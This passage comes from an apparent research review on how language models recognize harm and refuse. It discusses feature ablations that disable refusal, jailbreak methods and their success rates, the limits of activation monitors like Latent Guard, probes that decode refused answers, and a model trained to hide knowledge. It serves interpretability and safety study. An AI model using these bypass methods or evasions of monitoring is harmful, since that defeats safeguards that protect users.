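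Across all prompts, the search returned 110 different features for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma. These totals combine the sets for many prompts, so they are not the size of a single mechanism. Removing the features produced harmful answers to about 70% of the prompts in Llama and a third in Gemma. Removing equally large sets of randomly chosen active features produced no harmful answers in Llama and only five in Gemma.

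Many of the selected features (77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma) were inactive on the prompts they were selected for. Removing an inactive feature should change nothing. Yet when the researchers removed only the active features instead of all the selected ones, the number of harmful answers fell from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama and from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma. They conclude that removing some features causes inactive ones to switch on and preserve the refusal. Earlier researchers had named this kind of compensation the hydra effect.

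In Llama, at least, some of the compensation may be a side effect of the intervention. After the researchers removed the active features, 74% of the dormant ones switched on at chat-format tokens, about 97% of those at the token that opens the text. That token comes before the request, so activations there cannot depend on whether the request is harmful. Yeo and colleagues excluded the opening token from their own analysis because its activations are abnormally large, and they regard features that stand out there as probable noise. In Gemma, the dormant features switched on at a wider range of tokens, with only 16% of the activity at the opening one. Steering them upwards made Gemma describe meditation as harmful and, at higher strength, refuse to discuss it. The same test in Llama mostly produced broken sentences containing the word "no".

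To find features that work together, Prakash and colleagues used a factorization machine, a statistical model that gives weight to pairs of features as well as to single ones:

score = *w*₀ + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ (*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ)*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ

Here *x*ᵢ is the activation of feature *i*, *w*ᵢ is its individual weight, and the last sum runs over all pairs. Each feature has a short list of numbers *v*ᵢ, and two features interact strongly when their lists have a large product. The researchers fitted this model to activations from the harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. They then added features whose lists resembled those of the features they already had, bringing the totals to 1,509 in Llama and 3,178 in Gemma.

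In Llama, removing only the newly found features disabled refusal on 330 of the 372 prompts mentioned above. It also switched off 12% of the earlier features on average, and reduced the activation of those that stayed on by 81%. The new features therefore seem to help activate the earlier ones. In Gemma, removing the new features disabled refusal on only eight prompts and barely affected the earlier features, which Prakash and colleagues interpret as a sign of several parallel routes to refusal.

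They also take the analysis as evidence that features combine non-linearly, because in Llama the features that a linear probe ranked highest disabled refusal on only 101 prompts. This support is weaker, since the two methods select features by different rules, which could account for the gap. The features are also hard to interpret. Some concern harm or violence, but automatically generated descriptions link most to programming constructs and punctuation. When three people judged which kinds of harm a sample of Llama's features represented, their majority verdict matched the researchers' activation-based labels only 13% of the time.

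An ablation that changes nothing may be misleading, because backup features can take over from the ones removed. This also applies to removing a suspected draft of the harmful answer.

### When harm registers and the model answers anyway

If recognition and refusal are separate steps, one should sometimes occur without the other. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the models on 50 to 400 examples in which a harmful request received a compliant answer. The models began to answer other harmful requests as well, but their harmfulness scores at the last instruction token hardly moved, so the training had changed how they responded without removing the information that the requests were harmful.

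Results for jailbreaks are more mixed. Zhao and colleagues compared three types: strings of optimized text added after the request, role-play templates, and rewrites that try to persuade the model that the request is legitimate. The first two generally lowered the refusal score, but the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Some persuasive rewrites also lowered the harmfulness score below zero, making the activations resemble those for a harmless request.

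Yeo and colleagues compared disguised harmful requests that had succeeded with undisguised versions of the same requests. In Llama, the disguise reduced the activation of refusal features by 40% and of harm features by only 10%. In Gemma the reductions were 73% and 49%, so the disguise affected recognition too. Mishra and colleagues cite work by Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery in which effective jailbreaks suppress the representation of harmfulness. A model can therefore recognize harm and still fail to refuse, but this depends on the model and the disguise.

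### Thirty-eight readers on fifteen models

A harm signal that persists when a model fails to refuse would be useful for safety. Zhao and colleagues used their signal to build a monitor called Latent Guard. It averages the score *s* at the last instruction token over all layers and flags the request if the average is positive. On persuasive rewrites that had got past Llama 3, Latent Guard flagged 65%, while Llama Guard 3, a newer version of Meta's detector, flagged 6.8%. Latent Guard did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the narrow set of examples used to build it.

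Mishra and colleagues tested this approach more broadly in October 2026. They evaluated 38 readers, their term for methods that compute a harm score from activations, on 15 openly published models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and AI2 with up to 32 billion parameters. The readers included versions of Latent Guard, linear and small non-linear probes, and refusal directions, each applied at the last instruction token and at the last marker.

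Their first aim was to determine whether a reader tracks the harmfulness of the request or the model's plan to refuse it. They used disagreements between models. For two models A and B, they took only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π(A) be the probability that A's score ranks a prompt that A refused above one that A answered, and define π(B) in the same way. The test statistic is

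Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

If the two scores are the same function of the prompt, Π is 0. A and B made opposite decisions on these prompts, so if π(A) is 0.7, π(B) must be 0.3. If each score instead follows its own model's decisions, both values can be high. For instance, values of 0.8 and 0.7 give a Π of 0.5.

On prompts that the researchers had collected for this purpose, Latent Guard had a median Π of 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last marker. The probability that a model opens its reply with a refusing word, which directly reflects its decision, gave 0.45. These results support the separation that Zhao and colleagues described, using far more models and better labels. However, a low Π doesn't rule out a plan to refuse that all the models share, because such a plan would also give a Π of zero.

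Mishra and colleagues also examined which layers reflect the decision. Through about the first 40% of the layers, the reading at the last marker was as independent of the model's decision as the reading at the instruction token. Its link to the decision grew from 40–50% onwards and was strongest near the end.

The instruction-token reading was much less reliable at detecting harm in a test on 2,248 reworded requests. These included harmful requests written in slang or given a respectable justification, and harmless ones with violent-sounding words. Latent Guard ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier using only word frequencies managed 75%. That classifier had trained on more examples, but giving Latent Guard 20 times as many raised its figure only to 65%.

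Latent Guard can fail at either token on the same prompt, depending on the model. One harmless request asked for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 8B answered it, but Latent Guard raised a false alarm at the instruction token. Gemma 3 12B wrongly refused it, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the last marker, repeating the model's mistake.

Any monitor can catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts overall. To compare the readers fairly with the models' own refusals, the researchers set each threshold so that the reader flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

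| What flags the prompt | Harmful prompts caught | Π |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% | – |
| Latent Guard, last instruction token | 23% | 0.05 |
| Linear probe with 2,000 examples per class, last instruction token | 32% | 0.09 |
| Latent Guard, last marker | 44% | 0.42 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 24% | 0 |
| Classifier using sentence embeddings | 33% | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% | 0 |

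At the instruction token, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the model's own refusals in 13 of 15 models and did not catch more in any. A probe trained on many more examples only matched the refusals, and it did about as well as a classifier that used sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning from a separate, smaller model. At the last marker, Latent Guard did better than the refusals in 12 models. Across all 38 readers, only those that closely tracked the model's decision did better than the refusals.

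Much of that advantage came from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched each reply for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. In a sample of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitized answers or refusals without a stock phrase. The reading at the last marker is thus largely a finer measure of the model's reluctance, and it misses harmful requests that the model also misses. For example, when a prompt asked about fabricating invoices and gave fraud prevention as the reason, Gemma 3 12B explained the techniques, and none of the readers in that comparison flagged the prompt.

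The instruction-token reading had two advantages over the text classifiers. With 2,000 examples per class, the linear probe ranked persuasively framed requests better than the embedding classifier in all 15 models. It was also far better at not flagging harmless requests that contained alarming words, but only when the researchers set its threshold on those requests alone. At that threshold, it flagged 59% of harmless requests with jailbreak-style wrapping, while the models themselves refused 4%.

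At the end of the instruction, these readers mostly recover a judgement that a classifier could make from the text. The models may still make a deeper assessment of harm. Mishra and colleagues tested fairly simple readers at two tokens, which would have missed an assessment spread over several tokens. All of these experiments also concern single chat requests, not models that act through tools.

### A filter on requests

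All the signals these studies trace are responses to the request. The harm features that Yeo and colleagues found tend to match the words that activate them, such as "bomb". The harmfulness signal is present once the model has read the instruction, before it reaches the markers where refusal takes shape, and a classifier that cannot write an answer can reproduce most of that signal. A system that worked only in this way would be a filter and would not need to draft the harmful answer.

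These findings do not rule out that the model also forms an answer, because none of these researchers looked for one. The harmfulness direction is the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests. If harmful requests regularly led the model to start preparing harmful answers, the direction would include traces of that preparation. Zhao and colleagues note that activations can carry information about tokens the model has not yet written.

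At the last marker, the model's decision becomes readable only about halfway through the layers, so a compliant continuation could gain strength in the lower layers and lose out in the upper ones. Suppressing the harm features doesn't settle whether this happens, because a mechanism that blocks harmful answers would also have to recognize them. The evidence so far places the recognition of harm at early token positions, but it doesn't show whether the model ever considered the harmful answer.

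## Refused answers that can still be read from the model's internal states

The experiments on harm and refusal traced how a model classifies a request. Researchers have also looked for the answer itself, the words or figures the model would have given if it had not refused. Finding that answer in the activations of a model as it refuses would support late vetoing. Researchers have found traces of refused answers, but in the two main experiments they either altered the model's computation to get them or read the model's activations when it was not refusing anything.

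### Starting a reply from an early layer

Ghandeharioun and colleagues inferred that safeguards act in later layers partly from early decoding. In 2024 they gave harmful requests from AdvBench, a public set of 500, to two chat models with 13 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna. Vicuna is a version of the first Llama model fine-tuned on conversations users had shared. They kept the requests that drew a stock refusal phrase, 169 for Llama 2 and 157 for Vicuna. They then made each model choose the first token of its reply from the activation at one of layers 1 to 5, skipping the layers in between. From the second token on, the model ran normally.

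Three people rated each reply as safe, harmful or not informative. They could call a reply harmful even if it gave only part of the information or just seemed likely to go on to give it. Early decoding led to more harmful replies than normal generation in both models, especially Vicuna, and also to more uninformative ones. The raters often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.324, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

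Fluency fell because the early layers mostly process what the model has read, while the later layers work out which word should come next. A first token taken from layer 3 therefore often doesn't fit. The raters' instructions include two sample replies to a request about leaking data from a government database. One begins with "publicly", which could be the next word of the user's sentence, and then refuses. The other begins with the fragment "tery" and then complies.

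These samples also suggest why early decoding is weak evidence that a harmful answer exists in the early layers. Only the first token comes from those layers, and the complete model writes the rest. A model that normally opens with "I cannot" may be more likely to comply simply because its reply begins with another word. Researchers could test this by starting replies with random fragments, or with first tokens decoded from unrelated requests. If those replies were harmful just as often, the early layers would have contributed nothing specific to the request. Ghandeharioun and colleagues do not report such a control.

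The researchers repeated the method at later layers of Llama 2, using 100 requests that another model had reworded to look less harmful. An automatic rater judged that the undisturbed model answered 39% of them. Decoding from layer 25, the most effective single layer, gave 40%. The figure rose to 55% only when the researchers counted a request as answered if decoding from any layer after the 13th produced an answer. They conclude that different layers hold safeguards against different requests. However, trying many layers gives the model many chances to comply, so a fair comparison would give the undisturbed model as many attempts.

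### Predicting a figure that the model would not state

A refused answer is easier to look for when it is a number rather than a set of instructions, because researchers can measure how close a prediction is. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) used only questions with numerical answers, such as a country's average IQ, the divorce rate in an occupation or a politician's height. The questions covered 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. The models were the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi 6B.

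The models refused 63% of the questions on average, but the rate varied widely between quantities. The table gives the share of countries for which each model declined to answer.

| Question about a country | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | Yi 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average IQ | 79% | 96% | 58% |
| Percentage of people who are fat | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Homicide rate | 62% | 100% | 4% |
| Infant mortality | 10% | 100% | under 1% |
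| Population | 0% | 83% | 1% |

Many of these refusals have little to do with harm. Gemma 2 2B presumably declined to give populations because of uncertainty about the figures, and Shrivastava and Holtzman acknowledge that they chose some questions to prompt such refusals. A result about "refused knowledge" therefore covers some quantities that are not forbidden.

Shrivastava and Holtzman used two kinds of prompt to get answers the models would otherwise refuse to give, one based on worked examples and the other on role-play. They recorded the number in each reply and dropped the cases where the prompt failed. These numbers are only the models' outputs, and the researchers don't endorse them. Many of the quantities, such as average IQ, are hard to define or measure, and the researchers don't have true values for them.

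The activations came from a separate run. The model read the sentence "This document describes", followed by the name of a country or other entity, and the researchers recorded the activation *h* at the last token in every layer. They then fitted a linear probe:

predicted figure = *w* · *h*

The weights *w* are those that make the following sum as small as possible over the training examples, where *y* is the figure the model gave:

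Σ (*y* − *w* · *h*)² + λ|*w*|²

The second term penalizes large weights. Without it, the probe could fit the training examples perfectly and still predict badly, since an activation contains thousands of numbers and there are only 222 countries. Shrivastava and Holtzman tested the probe on entities that were not in its training data.

For a country's average IQ, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the models' figures was above 0.8 across the three models, which means the predictions accounted for more than 64% of the variation in the figures. For the other quantities, Gemma 2 9B's correlations were around 0.7 in most cases and above 0.9 in some, while those of the two smaller models were considerably lower. On average, correlations were highest for countries and lowest for political leaders and invented people. All these correlations are somewhat inflated because the researchers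 report the best-performing layer for each quantity.

### From the base model to the chat model

Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on the base versions of the three models, which answer such questions without special prompts, and applied them unchanged to the chat models' activations. For many quantities, especially those about countries, these probes predicted the chat model's figures about as well as probes trained on the chat model itself. They often did poorly for political leaders and invented people, where the probes trained on the chat models were also weak.

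Alignment training had apparently left some of this information in much the same form. That fits what Zhou and colleagues call the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gets its knowledge from the initial training and later training mostly shapes how it responds. It also fits Arditi and colleagues' finding that the refusal direction already exists in base models. Transfer doesn't show what a chat model does with the information when it refuses, because information it never uses would transfer equally well.

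To see whether the models use the information, Shrivastava and Holtzman asked them to compare entities, for example which of two countries has more income inequality. They sampled 15,000 pairs for each kind of entity and converted the answers into a score *s* for each one, using the Bradley-Terry model:

probability that A ranks above B = *e*^*s*(A) / (*e*^*s*(A) + *e*^*s*(B))

An entity that wins most of its comparisons gets a high score. In Gemma 2 9B, the probes' predictions of an occupation's average IQ and its percentage of women had rank correlations above 0.7 with these scores. Correlations were higher on average for countries.

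The abstract describes this as evidence that the models actively use the information, while the conclusion says more cautiously that the results hint at it. The cautious version is better supported. Each comparison concerns the same quantity as the original question, and the researchers again used a prompt that gets past refusals, so the result shows that a model's answers are consistent across two ways of asking. They did not test whether the information affects replies to other questions. Shrivastava and Holtzman give a hypothetical example of a model that recommends a less demanding degree because it associates the user's occupation with low IQ. Gemma 2 9B had refused the question about the percentage of women for only 10% of occupations, so one of the two clearest cases involves information the model rarely refused to give.

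### Three explanations for the country result

Suppose Gemma 2 9B declines to state a country's average IQ, gives 96 when a prompt gets past the refusal, and the probe predicts 95 from the model's activations. (These figures are invented.) At least three explanations could account for this.

The probe may be reading stored information about the country rather than a figure the model has worked out. The country's name activates much of what the model learned about the place, including its wealth, region and schools. The probe was trained on the figures for many other countries, so it may have learned to convert this information into a number close to the one the model would give. In that case the probe computes the 95, and the model's internal states need not contain it.

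The model may instead be preparing an answer. A document that describes a country is likely to contain statistics, so the model might be assembling some for later sentences. Or the model may fully work out the figure as an answer, which a mechanism added in alignment training then keeps out of the output. In that case, the probe would be reading the figure at a layer before that mechanism acts.

All three explanations predict a high correlation and are compatible with transfer from the base model, but the experiment's design favours stored information. The neutral sentence contains no question, so the model is not refusing anything and has no answer to block. The probes also used the same activations for all 11 quantities about countries and predicted many of them well, though the model was presumably not preparing to state each one.

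Shrivastava and Holtzman ran several controls, but none shows whether the probes read stored information or an answer the model had already formed. Testing on unseen countries rules out the possibility that the probes just memorized their training examples. The probes did poorly on invented people, which suggests that they work only when the model knows something about the entity. The researchers chose linear probes because these are less likely to work out the figure on their own, but they note that this is no guarantee.

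The most informative control used activations from the prompts that got past the refusals, taken when the model was about to give the figure. With the worked-example prompt, the correlation rose by more than 0.1 for nearly every quantity. With the role-play prompt, the change ranged from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.9. Shrivastava and Holtzman treat the improvement as small and conclude that the special prompts bring out beliefs the models already have, but a rise from 0.7 to 0.8 increases the share of variation explained from 49% to 64%. They also mention that the models may make up part of the figure in response to the prompt. If so, some of the answer forms only when the model is about to give it, as early filtering would predict.

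### Controls that would separate them

One missing control is to predict the model's IQ figures from its own answers about infant mortality, income and region, without using activations. If those predictions also correlated at 0.8, the probe would have detected little more than information about which countries are rich.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) studied requests written in encoded text, and its results depended heavily on the choice of control. Using a permutation test, which compares a result with chance by shuffling the data, the researchers could have claimed that their probe worked on 14 encodings. They claimed only two after comparing it with a baseline for text that could not be decoded. They also withdrew an attempt to use a transferred probe to find out whether encoded requests damage a model's representation of harm or leave it intact but unused. They had only correlations,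 not the intervention evidence that Arditi and colleagues had for the refusal direction.

A second control would use activations recorded while the model reads the real question and refuses it. Researchers could then test whether the IQ figure is easier to read from the activations when the user asks for it than when the user asks for the population. If the readings are equally good, the figure is probably background information, present whatever the user asks. Better readings could mean that the model had begun to work on the answer, or only that the question had brought in related facts.

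Gemma 2 9B refused to give an average IQ for 79% of countries and answered for the rest. Researchers could track how the model's IQ estimate develops from layer to layer in both groups. If the model vetoes answers late, the estimate should develop similarly in both until refusal overrides it. Under early filtering, it should develop only in the runs that end in an answer. The model probably did not refuse at random, so the groups may differ in other ways, and the comparison would need countries about which the model knows similar amounts.

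Settling the question would still require causal tests. The questions end just before the missing number, as in "The average IQ of a person from [country] is:", so a direct answer could start with that number. Researchers could therefore use the logit lens to check whether the middle layers favour it. They could also shift the activation along the probe's direction, as if the country's figure were higher, and see whether the favoured number changes even though the model still refuses. The table shows what each of the three explanations would predict in a run that ends in refusal.

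| Test | Stored information | Answer in preparation | Blocked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare how well the figure can be read when the user asks for it and when the user asks for something else | About the same | Better when asked | Better when asked |
| Look for the number among the words that the middle layers favour | Absent | Absent or weak | Present, then pushed down by later layers |
| Shift the activation along the probe's direction | No number to change | Little visible effect | The favoured number changes |
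| Cancel only what later layers do to push the number down | Still refuses | Still refuses | States the number |

The last test has the same weakness as ablating the refusal direction, because it might lead the model to work out an answer it had not already computed. Evidence that the number was already in the model's internal states would then have to come from the other rows.

These results concern single numbers. Shrivastava and Holtzman did not study requests for harmful instructions, and their findings may not carry over to such requests. A country's average IQ can be one of a model's many associations, but a plan for stealing someone's identity has many steps, which the model would have to choose and put in order. Even convincing evidence that a model suppressed a number would not show that models assemble whole plans before refusing.

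### Reading a model while it withholds something

Later work has come closer to observing an answer during the refusal itself. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a fact while denying that they knew it. One version of Gemma 2 9B learned that its user was female from 500 questions with answers that suited a woman, without being told so in any example. The researchers also trained it to say, when asked, that it did not know the user's gender. They mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations, because training on a narrow set of examples can leave traces that make a secret unrealistically easy to find.

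The researchers then checked that the model used the user's gender. On two-option questions whose right answer depended on it, the model did about as well as an untrained model given the gender in its prompt, while an untrained model without that information was near chance. When a user asked for their gender, the trained model replied that it had no information, but during that reply the logit lens and sparse autoencoder features showed strong signs of "female" in a middle layer.

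Cywiński and colleagues chose their examples for clarity, but they also tested the methods systematically. A smaller model, acting as an auditor, guessed the secrets more often when given these internal readings than with simple baselines. The most effective methods needed only the model's text.

This experiment fills two gaps left by the country probes. The readings come from the reply in which the model withholds the fact, and separate tests confirm that the fact affects its behaviour. The signal could still be merely stored information. Training taught the model to treat its user as a woman in every conversation, so "female" might be just as visible when she asks about the weather. To show that the model forms the answer and then blocks it, researchers would have to find that the signal grows when she asks about her gender and that something in the later layers then reduces it. Both the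 secret and the denial also come from special training, which may work differently from ordinary alignment training.

Other researchers use a second language model to describe activations in words. This could recover a whole refused answer, but the second model can also produce one from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such methods on questions about facts such as a country's currency. Llama 3 8B answered 64% correctly with the better method, and also 64% when it received the original text and no activations.

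They then taught the inspected model facts about invented people, which the describing model could not know, and both methods scored zero. When they instead taught the facts only to the describing model, it gave correct answers about people the inspected model had never heard of, up to 50% of the time for one type of fact, evidently from its own knowledge. So when a model refuses a request, a harmful answer in the description may come from the describing model.

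*Can Activation Oracles Bypass Safety Training?*, a post by an independent researcher, examines whether a refusing model forms the answer first. It calls its evidence "suggestive but not decisive" because it lacks the controls needed to rule out other explanations. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a partial remedy in which one model reconstructs text from an activation without seeing any question, and another answers questions from that text alone. This keeps the question from influencing the reconstructed text. But because the first model learns to reconstruct the input, it may recover the user's request more readily than anything the inspected model worked out in response.

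The tests with invented people suggest a better version of the country experiment. Researchers could teach a model arbitrary figures for invented countries, unrelated to anything else it learns about them, and then train it to refuse to state them. A probe could not infer these figures from a country's wealth or region, so if it predicted them for countries left out of its own training, it would have to be reading them from the model. Repeating the test while the model refuses, both when the prompt asks for the figure and when it does not, would help show whether the model retrieves the answer in order to withhold it.

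## Disabling the ability to write harmful answers

Researchers can damage the parts of a model that it needs to write harmful answers and see which other abilities remain, rather than search for a harmful answer inside a model that is refusing. If recognizing harm, refusing and writing harmful text depend on different parts, a model could refuse without using the parts that write harmful text. Comparing models from different stages of training shows how alignment training changes the ability to write harmful text, which base models already have.

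### Toxic language after preference training

An early experiment of this kind concerned offensive language, not refusals. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model that only continues text. Each MLP in the model contains thousands of units called neurons. A neuron responds to a particular pattern in the activation by adding a fixed vector. They found neurons whose vectors made insults and swear words more likely.

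They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of continuations, one toxic and one not, to make the nontoxic one more likely and the toxic one less likely. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke offensive text, the average score from an automatic toxicity detector fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic neurons had hardly changed. Instead, tiny changes throughout the earlier layers had shifted the activations so that they triggered these neurons less. When the researchers made seven of the neurons much more responsive, the score rose back to 0.458. They concluded that the training had bypassed what the model learned earlier without erasing it.

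Lee and colleagues also applied the logit lens to 295 prompts for which the original model's next word was a particular swear word. After the training, the layers that had promoted the word did so far less. This is closer to early filtering than to late vetoing, but the result covers only one word, in a model that does not refuse anything.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues later showed in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) that the explanation was incomplete. In GPT-2 medium and three newer models, setting only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model. Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons, including increased activity in some that push activations away from toxicity. Part of what Lee and colleagues had described as a bypass was therefore the work of neurons that counteract toxicity.

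### Scoring each weight

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the parameters that chat models use to write harmful answers. Their three main models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. They disabled refusal in a copy of each model and collected its answers to 412 requests from AdvBench. For each weight *W* (a single parameter) and each pair *x* of a request and its harmful response, they then calculated a signed importance score:

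*I*(*W*, *x*) = *W* × ∂*L*(*x*)/∂*W*, where *L*(*x*) = −log *p*(response | request)

The loss *L* is large when the model gives the response a low probability, and ∂*L*/∂*W* is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero therefore changes the loss by roughly −*I*. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and the rate is −0.2, so its score *I* is −0.1. Removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful response less likely. The weights with the most negative average scores contribute most to harmful responses. Weights with positive scores suppress harmful responses, so removing them makes a model more harmful.

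Some of the supporting weights also matter for ordinary tasks. To protect these, Orgad and colleagues scored every weight again on 412 harmless instructions with suitable responses. This time they ignored the sign, because they wanted to keep any weight with a large influence in either direction. They removed the weights that ranked high for harmful responses and did not rank high for harmless ones:

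removed weights = top fraction *q* for harmful responses, minus top fraction *p* for harmless responses

They chose *q* and *p* by trying different values on separate requests. For Llama, *q* was 0.004% and *p* was 0.07%. Pruning, which sets the selected weights to zero, removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters, or up to about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

### Fewer harmful answers and more refusals

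Orgad and colleagues tested the models on requests from a separate collection, covering malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content. The StrongREJECT classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1 according to how willing the model was to comply and how specific and relevant its information was. Because intact models refuse most direct requests, the researchers used eight methods to get past refusals. Some changed the request or the start of the reply, and others altered the model. The table shows average scores before and after pruning for three of these methods. The tests with very long prompts used HarmBench requests.

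| Method of getting past refusals | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests with added instructions | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Very long prompts | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Further training on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

In the strictest test, the researchers combined two methods so that the models could hardly refuse. Pruning cut Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46, so the larger one could still write a good deal of harmful text.

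Pruning weights selected for one kind of harm also reduced other kinds. For example, when the researchers selected weights using only malware requests, pruning them sharply reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The researchers had excluded requests that fell into both the pruning category and the test category. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other but hardly at all with the set for general-knowledge questions. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, an earlier version of the paper, described a single mechanism behind all these harms. The revised version claims only that the kinds of harm share components, which the overlap supports better.

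The models kept most of their other abilities. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Instruction-following declined the most. Removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the models had almost no effect on harmful answers or on general ability. The method does not isolate every ability. When Orgad and colleagues used it on factual recall, harmful answers declined roughly in step with factual accuracy.

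Pruning also made the models refuse more. Llama's refusal rate rose from 85% to 99% on direct harmful requests, and from 2.3% to 70.1% on harmless questions about personal finance. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of the finance questions, but the 14-billion-parameter model now opened 73% of its replies with an apology, and the larger one 45.9%. Orgad and colleagues chose finance because models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those for insider trading strategies. They infer that some of the pruned weights normally inhibit refusal.

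That inference follows from the scoring, because anything that makes a model less likely to refuse also makes a harmful response more likely. Weights that favour complying will therefore get negative scores even if they contribute nothing to the content. The strictest test partly addresses this, since harmful answers became rarer even when the models could hardly refuse. Many replies were incoherent, with some repeating a single character. Llama answered one request about identity theft with a fragment that called it "not safe, legal, and healthy topic". This looks like a garbled refusal, so some of the incoherence may come from a tendency to refuse that the intervention didn't fully remove.

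### Recognizing harm without being able to write it

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether pruned models still understood harm by asking them whether requests were harmful and why. Another model, Cohere's Command A, graded the explanations from 1 to 5. The pruned models now refused many of these tasks too, so the researchers bypassed the refusals before measuring the abilities. Only the refusal rates in the table come from replies without this bypass.

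| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | Qwen2.5 14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers to harmful requests | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
| Quality of explanations | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Requests for an explanation refused | 50% → 100% | 1% → 99% |

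The models could still recognize and explain harm far better than they could write harmful answers. The researchers call these abilities "largely intact", which is somewhat generous. Llama began to label almost a third of harmless requests as harmful, and Qwen's explanations got noticeably worse.

The researchers also pruned weights behind refusal, and the models then wrote harmful answers readily. Neuroscientists call this pattern, in which either ability can be damaged while sparing the other, a double dissociation. It suggests that refusing and writing harmful text rely on different parts of the model. Any two of the sets of weights behind generating, refusing, detecting and explaining harm overlapped by less than 3.3%.

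The other abilities were harder to separate. After one form of refusal pruning, Qwen explained that a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous. The researchers found no way to remove Llama's ability to detect harm without damaging its language ability and general knowledge.

Refusal also depends on a narrower range of layers than harmful writing does. Removing the refusal weights from only five to seven consecutive layers disabled refusal as much as removing them from every layer. In Llama, these were layers 11 to 15, counting the first of its 32 layers as 0. For harmful writing, no range of up to half the layers had the full effect in either Qwen model, and in Llama only the 16-layer range from layer 2 to layer 17 did.

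### When the separation appears in training

AI2 publishes its OLMo 3 models at several stages of training, so Orgad and colleagues could check when the ability to write harmful answers becomes separable from general ability. They pruned the 7-billion-parameter version at each stage using many settings, and recorded the largest drop in harmful answers among the settings that lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by no more than 10 percentage points.

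The table compares two conditions. In both, the researchers gave the model the start of a compliant reply. In the second, they also disabled its refusal mechanism, but only at stages where the model had learned to follow instructions.

| Stage of training | Fall in harmful answers, refusal mechanism in place | Fall in harmful answers, refusal mechanism disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | – |
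| Mid-training | 54.7% | – |
| Extension to longer texts | 77.6% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example replies | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference training with DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning seems to work mainly by strengthening refusal. With the refusal mechanism intact, pruning raised the share of replies that refused or added warnings from 46% to 96%. When the researchers disabled that mechanism, most of the benefit disappeared. From preference training onwards, pruning cut harmful answers almost as much without the mechanism as with it. Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training first adds a refusal mechanism and later concentrates the ability to write harmful answers in a small set of weights that can be pruned.

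The accuracy limit is generous for a model that starts below 50%, but the jump after preference training does not depend on it. With a limit of five points, the falls with refusal disabled are 38.5%, 83.1% and 72.8% for the last three stages. All the figures are best cases, because the researchers picked the most effective setting and tested on requests from AdvBench, which also supplied the examples for scoring.

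The cause of the change is less certain. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning on 2.1 million examples and preference training on 150,000 pairs, both of which include safety data. Exposure to safety data alone therefore can't explain the difference. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the change may need prolonged training, and say that only a controlled experiment could show whether DPO itself is responsible.

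Greater separability also did not mean safer replies. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 chat model gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of Sorry-Bench requests after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised the rate, which was still 3.9% at the end of training. The separation Orgad and colleagues measured therefore cannot be explained only by models refusing more often.

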